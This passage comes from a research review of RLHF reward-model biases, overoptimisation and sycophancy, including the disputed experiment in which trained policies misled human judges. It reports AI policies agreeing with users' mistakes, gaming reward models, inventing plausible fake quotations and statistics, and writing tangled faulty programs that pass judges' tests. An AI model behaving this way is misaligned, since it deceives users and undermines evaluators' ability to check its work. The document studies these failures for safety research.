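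The repair worked well for length and hedging. The AllenAI model's accuracy on long correct solutions rose from 56% to 76%, with almost no change on short ones. This suggests that the model had been reacting to length rather than to mistakes introduced by padding. DeBERTa fell to 47% on long solutions, about the same as guessing. For hedging, the average loss of accuracy dropped from 22.6 points to about zero. When the researchers combined these repairs with one for the order of answers, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

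On academic questions, Skywork Llama 8B originally preferred the plain version of an answer to the hedged one almost every time, whether it ranked the answers to the question correctly (99.7%) or incorrectly (98.6%). Removing the hedging direction lowered these rates to 65% for questions it ranked correctly and 34% for those it ranked incorrectly. The model had some information about when it was likely to be wrong, but its preference for confident wording had masked it.

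However, the repair can do harm when it removes too much. In a related test, answers ended with a label of low, medium or high confidence. Completely removing the directions for these labels made the preferred label a worse guide to correctness in both Llama-based models, but removing half of each direction did not.

### Why the repair failed for agreement

The same method gave mixed results for sycophancy. The table shows some of the rates before and after the repair.

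| Reward model and questions | Follows a wrong user after being right | Follows a right user after being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B, mixed reasoning | 37% → 16% | 57% → 17% |
| Skywork Llama 8B, mixed reasoning | 31% → 18% | 36% → 16% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B, academic subjects | 50% → 36% | 83% → 37% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B, school maths | 76% → 89% | 96% → 28% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B, academic subjects | 35% → 36% | 36% → 38% |

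In the first three rows, the repair reduced both harmful and helpful agreement. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the repaired Skywork Qwen 8B would spoil 64 rankings and correct 17 if users were right half the time, a net loss of 47 compared with 89 before the repair. If users were right 80% of the time, the repair would cut the net gain from 33 to 1. The repair made the AllenAI model worse in both respects on maths.

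The direction that Fein and colleagues removed separates agreement from disagreement, whether or not the user is right. Answers that support correct and mistaken users may be much the same along this direction, so removing it affects both. To tell the two kinds of answer apart, the reward model has to judge whether the user's claim is true.

A further test supports this explanation. A simple classifier could tell long answers from short ones almost perfectly using the activations of the four newer models, but it was much worse at telling agreement with right users from agreement with wrong ones. On that task it scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fein and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a more complex bias than length. The two tests are not quite comparable, though, because the classifier only had to detect length, whereas it had to separate good agreement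 from bad. Agreement itself might be easy to detect.

The difference between a pleasing phrase and real sycophancy also matters when judging other repairs. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to a small preference dataset, putting it in the preferred answer 80% of the time and in the rejected answer otherwise. They trained one policy with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that was penalised during training if the phrase affected its scores. With the ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 93% of test prompts. The best version of the penalty cut this to 20% of prompts.

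This is a large improvement, but a program could find the phrase without looking at the prompt. The user's suggested answer was also always correct in this dataset, so telling the user they were right was not a mistake. The experiment shows that retraining can remove a verbal habit, but not that it can teach a reward model when to disagree.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Making a reward model less biased can still produce a worse policy. This can happen when suppressing one bias makes training exploit another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They tested a simple length penalty by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, against Skywork Llama 8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from Skywork's score for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer, and trained four policies at each setting. Stated confidence in the table is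 the probability the model gave that its own answers to open trivia questions were correct.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
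| Correct answers changed to wrong ones when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended and did no harm on multiple-choice questions. But at the highest setting the policy became slightly more confident and much less accurate on open questions, and its stated confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were correct. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words and already received lower scores from the reward model. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

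Most of the damage was to accuracy, although the name "bias substitution" emphasises confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and 15 of the 19 extra points came from the fall in accuracy. A preference for confident wording doesn't obviously explain why the policy got more answers wrong, and the researchers did not test directly whether the policy earned more of its reward from confidence. They used only one reward model and one starting policy, and the 41% has a wide margin of error, from 29% to 52%.

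Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the starting model, even though this same reward model's accuracy fell by 27 points when correct answers were hedged in the tests by Fein and colleagues. So RLHF does not always fail by optimising approval, even when the reward model has a strong bias that a policy could exploit. One possible reason is that training can only amplify differences among the answers a policy already gives, and this policy may rarely have hedged. Giving a high probability is also not quite the same as leaving out a hedge.

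The result doesn't show that RLHF is harmless in general. The run lasted only 600 steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The developer had also already trained the starting model to follow instructions, which may have made it overconfident before the experiment began.

### Why a fixed set of answers cannot reveal the problem

Developers usually check a repaired reward model by having it score a fixed set of answers. They can confirm that length no longer affects the scores and that better answers still score higher. But the repair's effect on a policy also depends on how length, confidence and accuracy are correlated in that policy's own answers, and these correlations may differ from those in the test set.

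Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from the test set can settle the matter, even if the developers know the true reward of every answer in it. In an example adapted from their proof, each answer has a length, a confidence and an accuracy, measured in standard deviations from the base policy's average. The reward model adds up all three, but the developers care only about accuracy. The three are unrelated in the test set, so removing length from the sum looks like a complete success.

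The developers now train two base policies with the repaired reward model. Policy A's longer answers tend to be less confident (correlation −0.5) and more accurate (0.5). Policy B's longer answers tend to be less accurate (−0.5) and are no more or less confident. The other features are unrelated. At pressure 1, each feature's average rises by its covariance with the reward, which gives the following averages after training.

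| | Policy A, original reward | Policy A, repaired reward | Policy B, original reward | Policy B, repaired reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The repair makes policy A more confident and less accurate, as in the experiment. It makes policy B more accurate without changing its confidence. The test set gives the same result for both because neither policy wrote the answers in it. Adding more answers or measuring more features doesn't help if the answers still come from a source other than the policy being tested.

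To check whether a repair has shifted the bias elsewhere, developers can optimise a policy against the reward model before and after the repair, using best-of-N or a short training run, and compare the answers. They need to measure accuracy and other likely biases as well as the one they repaired. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward-model bias and found none that reported enough to show it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. If the test answers come from the base policy, developers can also estimate the effect of optimisation by giving more weight to high-scoring answers, but this becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the base policy rarely gives.

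The same gap appears with real reward models. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the effect. Across answers to all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The repair by Fein and colleagues did better, improving the selected answers for four of the five reward models, though it made them worse for the AllenAI model.

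Length can also be part of what the user wants, so removing its influence can cause request failures. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and colleagues on two corrections for length, one that balanced the training data and one that gave the reward model a separate output for length. Both more than doubled the reward model's errors on prompts where raters had preferred the longer answer. A correction that treats all prompts alike makes the reward model worse at identifying when extra length is useful, such as when a user asks for a detailed explanation.

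## How quality changes as training against a reward model continues

A biased reward model does no harm until a policy is trained against it, and the harm can take a while to appear. If "first" means first in time, the evidence has to come from measuring policies as that training continues. The main studies that did this with human ratings date from 2020 to 2022 and used versions of GPT-3. The newer runs below use automatic measures of quality, which are cheaper but don't directly measure rater approval.

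### What improved in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank answers and also record whether each answer attempted the right task, whether it followed explicit constraints such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less", and whether it invented facts. The raters judged InstructGPT better than GPT-3 on all three.

In one published example of this kind of change, the prompt contained a news passage about US employment and asked for one bullet point of evidence for a positive trend and one for a negative trend. GPT-3 ignored the request and continued the article. InstructGPT wrote two bullet points, but the positive one said that recent job gains had been larger than in earlier months, whereas the passage said that gains had slowed. GPT-3's failure is obvious at a glance, but a rater would have to go back to the passage to catch InstructGPT's mistake.

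The comparison with GPT-3 combines the effects of two stages of training, because GPT-3 had neither been trained to imitate example answers nor gone through RLHF. Automatic tests of the largest model separate these effects. The first two rows of the table use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that models often answer by repeating common myths, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. The last row uses SQuADv2, a reading test scored by word overlap with the expected answer.

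| | GPT-3 | After imitation | After RLHF | After RLHF with ordinary text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 28% | 52% | 76% | 71% |
| True and informative answers | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
| Reading test (out of 100) | 64 | 58 | 44 | 60 |

Imitation made many more answers true, but RLHF produced nearly all of the increase in answers that were both true and informative. RLHF also lowered the reading test score by 14 points, which the team more than recovered by mixing updates on ordinary text into the training. Part of the drop may be due to style, since extra words reduce the overlap with the reference answer even when the response is right.

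Training for longer had a similar effect. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of training for their smallest model, its scores on SQuADv2 and another reading test started above GPT-3's and fell slightly below them as training continued, even with ordinary text mixed in. The effect is small, but it shows accuracy on well-defined tasks rising above the starting model's and then falling during RLHF.

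After training, InstructGPT still sometimes accepted a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It also performed worse when a prompt contained several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It hedged too much as well, for example by replying that nobody could accurately predict what a cannonball fired at a pumpkin would do. Ouyang and colleagues give no rates for these failures.

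They suspect that the hedging came from their own instructions, which told raters to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty. If so, the developers caused this approval failure themselves. Fein and colleagues found the opposite bias in newer reward models, which gave hedged answers lower scores. The failures on false premises seem to have a different cause, since few training prompts contained any.

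The measured fall in request failures depends on raters noticing them. A separate group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT by about the same margin, so the policy had not just learned the tastes of the original 40. But the new raters probably missed the same kinds of failure as the old ones. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers overlooked many places where a confident text misstated the request, so the real improvement may be smaller than the ratings indicate. There probably was a real improvement, though, because GPT-3's failures were so often obvious.

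### Summaries that people came to dislike

InstructGPT's results compare finished models, whereas Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, varied how strongly they optimised policies against a reward model. They trained the policies to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, using one reward model and a range of KL penalties. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the summaries the posters had written.

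People liked the summaries more after light optimisation against the reward model. With further optimisation their ratings fell, although the reward model predicted that they would keep rising. Under the strongest optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Each level of optimisation is a separate policy, so these results show what happens as optimisation increases, and only indirectly what happens during a single training run.

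In the falling part of the curve, raters liked the summaries less as training continued. In the terms used by Wen and colleagues, training reward went up while human reward went down. The policy was producing summaries that the reward model overrated and people did not like, so the reward model had failed to predict approval. An approval failure in the strict sense, where the policy learns to please raters at the expense of quality, would show up as ratings that rise while the summaries get no better.

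Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern with ROUGE, a score that involves no rater and measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. When they used best-of-N to select for ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a lower level than with the reward models. Optimising hard for any imperfect score should therefore make quality rise and then fall, so this pattern is not evidence that raters favour flattery or confidence.

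Length may have played a part. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the largest reward model tested preferred it only 63% of the time. The same reward model chose the original 97% of the time over a version that swapped the roles of the people in the post, so its choices also depended on content. Differences in length explained about a third of the larger RLHF model's advantage over a model trained only by imitation.

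Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarisation project that comes closer to a real approval failure. Its policy mostly copied sentences from the source text. Raters liked this, but the researchers thought the summaries were fairly poor, so a plot of ratings against optimisation pressure would have looked like a success throughout. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their raters closely and checking their work, until raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Their own curve therefore comes from a project that took unusual care to prevent approval failures.

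Ouyang and colleagues found a rougher version of the same result on general requests with InstructGPT. They tried different values of β, the strength of the KL penalty, and had people rate the answers. Ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02. They were poor with no penalty and with a penalty of 2, which holds the policy close to where it started.

### A large reward model in place of people

Collecting human ratings at every level of optimisation pressure is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion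 parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas describe the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and let a and b be constants that depend on the reward model. Then:

best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

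reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

Gold scores are scaled so that 0 is the base policy's average and 1 is one standard deviation above that average. The constant a sets how quickly quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly further optimisation reduces quality.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of draws:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The gold score peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero, so the best distance is d = a/(2b) and the score there is a²/(4b). If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 148 draws to reach.

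| Answers drawn (N) | KL divergence | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first 16 draws, and choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives about the same quality as choosing the best of 4. Quality falls slowly after its peak because KL grows only with the logarithm of N. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it still held at 60,000, well beyond the data they had used to choose it.

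For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the peak is a gold score of 1.36 at a distance of about 2.7. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues note that it probably fails near the start of training, so it is a poor guide to which failure begins first early in a run.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same change in score. Plotting both failures against KL divergence can therefore show which comes first within one method, but the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same optimisation pressure in another. Adding a KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping the run early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

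### What delays the fall

Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of b. Halving b in the example above moves the peak from 148 draws to about 24 million and doubles the best achievable score from 1 to 2. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

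Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. They tested only these two sizes, and both models were far weaker than current ones. They caution that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow this pattern.

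Developers can also collect new ratings partway through and retrain the reward model. If they split a total distance d into k equal rounds, and a and b stay the same in each, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gold score of b · d · log k. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work that found roughly the same pattern, with retraining on fresh human feedback slowing overoptimisation but bringing smaller gains each time.

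### What the gold score leaves out

In these runs, the proxy score pulls ahead of the gold score well before the gold score starts to fall. Suppose a proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, and the noise varies as much as the gold score. Selecting answers that score 4 above average on the proxy gives answers that are only 2 better on average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but quality still rises as selection gets stricter.

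This simple kind of noise can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping. In other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, they saw optimised policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. A user who wanted a short answer would say the model had missed the request, and here that failure appeared late, as a result of optimisation.

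The experiment can't show which human weaknesses a policy exploits, because a gold model takes the place of human raters. That model was trained on raters' choices, so it may reflect their preferences. If raters favour agreement, the gold model probably scores it highly too, and a policy that learns to agree with users' mistakes will raise both scores. The plot would then show an approval failure as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this second source of overoptimisation, the gap between what raters choose and what people really want. Their example is the robot hand that only seemed to grasp.

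The measured gap is between two reward models. It shows how much damage comes from learning a standard imperfectly, even when the standard is perfectly consistent, so raters who never made a mistake would not prevent this damage.

### Runs with newer models

More recent work confirms some of these findings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the design with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The gains from optimisation grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The survey also reports that DPO and related methods get worse at high KL divergence.

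The early gain is less dependable. *Better Call Reward* follows a policy training on legal questions against an automatic proxy score.

| Training step | Proxy score | Accuracy | "Confidence theater" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.35 | 50% | 0.89 |
| 30 | −0.34 | 44% | 0.92 |
| 45 | −0.09 | 33% | 0.94 |

*Better Call Reward* (2026) uses the last column to measure how much an answer looks like a lawyer's work. Accuracy was falling by the second checkpoint, less than a tenth of the way through the run. These figures come from only 84 questions, but a larger test of 320 gave the same result. By the end of training, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, while the answers had gained citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words. The paper's title uses the term "strategic abstention" for this behaviour. If the policy was avoiding definite answers while sounding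 more expert, it was failing the request and making its answers look better at the same time.

Other runs show no such collapse. The policies that Lamparth and colleagues trained for 600 steps without a length penalty kept the same accuracy as their starting model. What a policy exploits can also be arbitrary. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. An apology may please a rater once, but people are unlikely to have wanted one in every answer.

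These runs give good evidence that score and quality diverge later in training when a policy is optimised heavily against a fixed reward model. The evidence that policies first get better at following requests is also fairly good, but it comes mainly from InstructGPT, whose base model missed requests constantly. A modern policy that already follows instructions has less to gain, so its decline could begin almost at once. Joining the early gain and the later decline into one sequence takes some inference, because none of these runs counted missed requests and false agreement at successive checkpoints. The decline also can't be attributed to pleasing raters, since in the one study that asked people about increasingly optimised summaries, they liked the final ones less.

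### Agreement before any RLHF

Sycophancy may not fit this sequence if the base policy already has it. Perez and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, had models answer questions after a user described their background and opinions. According to Yao and colleagues, large pretrained models in that study already tended to side with the user, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Shapira and colleagues cite the study among evidence that sycophancy rises with model size. In these results, model size mattered more than the length of training on human feedback.

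The blogger nostalgebraist disputed this in a 2023 post, *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, after running one of the same tests on OpenAI's models. The base model davinci agreed with the user 56.7% of the time and davinci-002 52.6%, where 50% would mean no tendency either way. Changing the end of the prompt moved these figures by only a few points. Only some of the models that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions clearly tended to agree with the user.

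One possible explanation is that Anthropic's models with no RLHF were not plain base models. If Anthropic had already trained them to imitate a polite and helpful assistant, they could have learned to agree with users from that training. But this can't explain every result, because Yao and colleagues also cite work by Wei and colleagues that found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models and found that instruction training increased it.

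Yang and colleagues ran the opinion test from Perez and colleagues on three open models at successive stages of training. The table shows how often each model sided with the user at each stage.

| | Base model | After imitation | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71% | 92% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 72% | 80% | 82% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72% | 85% | 92% |

All three base models agreed with the user well above half the time, and most of the rise in the table came before preference training. In SmolLM3, it came even before imitation, in an extra training stage after the main pretraining. But recent base models were probably trained on many chatbot conversations from the web, so some of their agreement could come from the RLHF of earlier models. The original davinci came out before ChatGPT, so its agreement could not have come from that source.

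Even when base models do follow the user in a multiple-choice test, much of what looks like deference may just be the effect of having recently read the suggested answer's letter. Yao and colleagues compared claims such as "I think the answer is B" with the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing. The bare mention had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

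They also found that two kinds of sycophancy appear at different stages of training. Base models already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. The tendency to give up a correct answer after an objection that gave no reasons came mainly with further training. This may explain part of the disagreement, since Perez and colleagues studied opinions stated in the prompt and other researchers studied objections.

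Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved versions from 30 families of training runs. They wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict than after a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, this figure rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps when the developers added instruction-style text late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until imitation training raised it from 10 points to 27. Between the base model and the release, the figure typically rose or fell by 11 points.

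These base models gave way in conversation more than those Yao and colleagues tested, probably because Huang and Cai supplied the model's verdict, so it was often defending an answer it would not have given. Their results also show that a lot can change while the average stays stable. Which questions a model gave way on depended mostly on its later training. For Tülu 3 8B, the version saved after preference training predicted these questions well, removing 85% of the error left after accounting for how the model behaved without pressure. A different model trained from the same base removed only 19%.

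So sycophancy need not start with RLHF, which can preserve, amplify or reduce an existing tendency and change which questions trigger it. Request failures can also predate RLHF, and they were more common in GPT-3 than in InstructGPT. Raters could see when GPT-3 had ignored an instruction, and RLHF made this much rarer. Sycophancy has shown no such consistent fall, which would be expected if raters often don't notice or don't mind when a model agrees with a user's mistake.

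## A disputed experiment on training models to persuade raters

Wen and colleagues reported an approval failure in the strict sense, which the summarisation runs had not produced, at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. People approved more of the models' answers after training, although the answers got no better. Another team then found that in the reading half of the experiment, the reward model had never received the texts the questions were about.

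### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task uses QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model has to choose between the correct answer and the wrong one that tempted most readers, then argue for its choice. In the programming task, it has to write a Python program that passes every test. Both outcomes can be checked, so a wrong choice or a faulty program is a request failure, whatever a judge thinks of it.

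Wen and colleagues trained two reading policies, each with its own reward model. The task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on 8,525 arguments about reading questions. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with the judges' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the judges' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and better than the full set of tests did (0.49).

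The policies were small models with about 7 billion parameters. The team first trained them to imitate either human arguments or correct programs, then optimised them against these rewards.

To measure the effect, the team hired 35 experienced readers, including teachers and editors, and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes per answer and could look at the passage. The students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups rated how confident they were that each answer was correct, and only ratings above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from before or after training.

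### Approval rose but correctness did not

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose in all of them.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges approved, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

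The last row covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

We can also use the first two rows to work out how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. A judge errs by approving a wrong answer or by not approving a right one. If correctness stays the same, approved wrong answers rise by half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate, and approved right answers rise by half the difference. With the general reward, approved wrong answers grew by about 8 points, as a share of all answers, and approved right answers by about 1. With the task-specific reward, approved wrong answers grew by about 11 points and approved right answers fell by about 5. In programming, almost all of the extra approval went to faulty programs.

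The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the policy was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the setting, made more errors after the policy was trained, so the increase didn't come from just a few gullible judges.

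As a control, the team trained separate policies with true correctness as the reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. On the reading task, the arguments were often so unconvincing that judges marked themselves unsure, because the reward did not depend on how well the policy argued. The control supports the team's view that imperfect training rewards made the original policies more persuasive. The dispute is about how imperfect those rewards were and whether ordinary RLHF has the same flaw.

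### How the answers misled people

The reading model invented evidence even before training, but the judges often noticed because the evidence was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with what looked like quotations full of statistics on national research spending. The judge agreed and cited the statistics as a reason.

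The trained model also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even judges who checked the passage. Before training, the model sometimes started out arguing for one answer and ended up arguing for the other. After training, it argued for the same answer throughout, and the flaws in its reasoning were subtler.

In programming, faulty programs from the base policy typically failed the first test a judge wrote, but those from the trained policy could pass all of them. The trained policy's faulty programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on tests. In one pair, the base policy's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clear layout let the judge find the mistake. The trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the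 judge wrote.

Some of the changes that misled the judges were real improvements. The judges often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained policy made fewer such mistakes. This made the programs better, but it also removed a clue that they might have other errors.

### Questions without their passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a re-examination of the experiment, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in December 2025. They had set out to build on the original code. When they reran the reading task with the general reward, they got the same pattern on the automatic measures. The reward model's score rose and accuracy fell slightly.

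They also noticed that each trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting version supplied with the code already chose B for 88.5% of questions. If the correct answers are evenly split, a policy can be right about half the time without using its input, by always giving the same letter.

The code turned out to cut off the stories to fit a limit of 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to check whether each shortened story still contained enough to settle the question. It classified 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories as insufficient. Those figures rest on a model's judgment, but GPT-4o chose the right answer 95% and 92% of the time when it had the full stories.

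The reward model received even less. Its input was the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, without the story. It could give high scores to arguments that resembled good ones, but it couldn't check them against the story. Using its input better would not have solved this, whereas it could help a reward model that neglects a question it has been given. The reward model here was an extreme case of the partly informed rater in the theory of partial observation.

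By the covariance rule, a reward that scores right and wrong answers alike should leave accuracy at its starting level of about 52%. The policy could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, so the argument was the main thing left to optimise.

Correctness improved in the control run, which complicates this account a little. If that run used the same shortened stories, the policy could learn something about the right answers when the reward depended on them. The minority of questions that were still answerable may have been enough to learn from, or the wording of the answers may have revealed which were right in some cases.

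### What happened with the full text

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take much longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. In a further run, they removed the story again but kept the other changes.

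| | Original code, rerun | All three changes | Changes kept, text missing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Story given to the policy | Shortened | Full | Shortened |
| Story given to the reward model | None | Full | None |
| Reasoning before the answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy | Slightly down, near chance | Up to about 70% | Near chance |
| Reward rose while accuracy fell | Yes | No | No |

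With all three changes, the policy could find the right answer and the reward model could check it. Accuracy rose from below 50% to about 70%, and the reward rose with it. This is strong evidence that the missing text had kept the original policy from improving.

The evidence that the missing text caused the harmful pattern is weaker. The pattern did not return in the last run, even though the text was missing again. Chandna and colleagues write in their summary that the pattern was "entirely due to issues 1 and 2", meaning the two kinds of missing text, but their runs don't support this. Either the newer model or the new prompts had already been enough to remove the pattern, and they did not test these separately. They argue that the original result is fragile in either case, because it disappears with a different model or with modest changes to the prompts.

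The prompts may matter more than they seem to, because the new one instructed the reward model to distrust any quotation that a checker had not matched to the story. If the checker still ran when the story was missing, the reward model had some protection against invented evidence, which the original reward model lacked.

The criterion in the table's last row is also narrower than the original finding, which doesn't require accuracy to fall. Wen and colleagues found that people approved more answers while correctness stayed about the same. The policy in the last run also stayed near chance. Only human judges could have determined whether it became more persuasive, and the re-examination did not repeat the human study.

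Chandna and colleagues reran only the general-reward setting, partly because they lacked computing power. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They expect the task-specific setting to have the same fault, because its reward model also lacked access to the story. They don't deny that RLHF can create incentives to mislead people, but they argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how often that happens in a standard set-up, which Wen and colleagues had claimed to be using.

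### The original team's reply

The version of the re-examination posted on LessWrong, an online forum, includes a reply from the original team. They say they left the story out to imitate raters who don't have time to check every answer against a long text. They say they meant the reward to be flawed, but didn't ask the policy to deceive anyone or reward deception directly. They also say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the leading laboratories can. They stand by the claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

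They cite as precedents two studies in which judges also had to assess arguments about stories they had not read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human experts argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right 74% of the time when they heard a single expert and 84% when two experts argued opposite sides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the experts were language models, and human judges were right 78% of the time with one expert and 88% with two.

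The single-expert condition is meant to resemble a worst case of RLHF. When Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to make a single expert more persuasive, an AI judge's accuracy fell, because the expert's case improved more when it was arguing for the wrong answer. This is independent evidence that optimising for a judge's approval can mislead the judge. But the expert was assigned a side, whereas a policy trained with RLHF can also win approval by giving the right answer.

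The precedents also differ from the disputed experiment in that the experts had the whole story and the judges could see which quotations came from it word for word. Khan and colleagues warn that without such checks, an expert arguing for the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer was correct. The policy that invented research statistics did something similar.

The reply is more convincing for the task-specific reward than for the general one. The task-specific reward was trained on data from the study by Khan and colleagues, whose judges had not read the stories, so leaving the stories out partly reproduced those judges' situation. For the general reward, the raters were Chatbot Arena voters, who judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, and someone asking about a story would normally have to supply it.

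The team also has a point about hurried raters. Even with the passage, raters were wrong about 41 to 43% of the time before the model was trained. Three minutes is much too short to read a 5,000-token passage, so having it did not help raters much.

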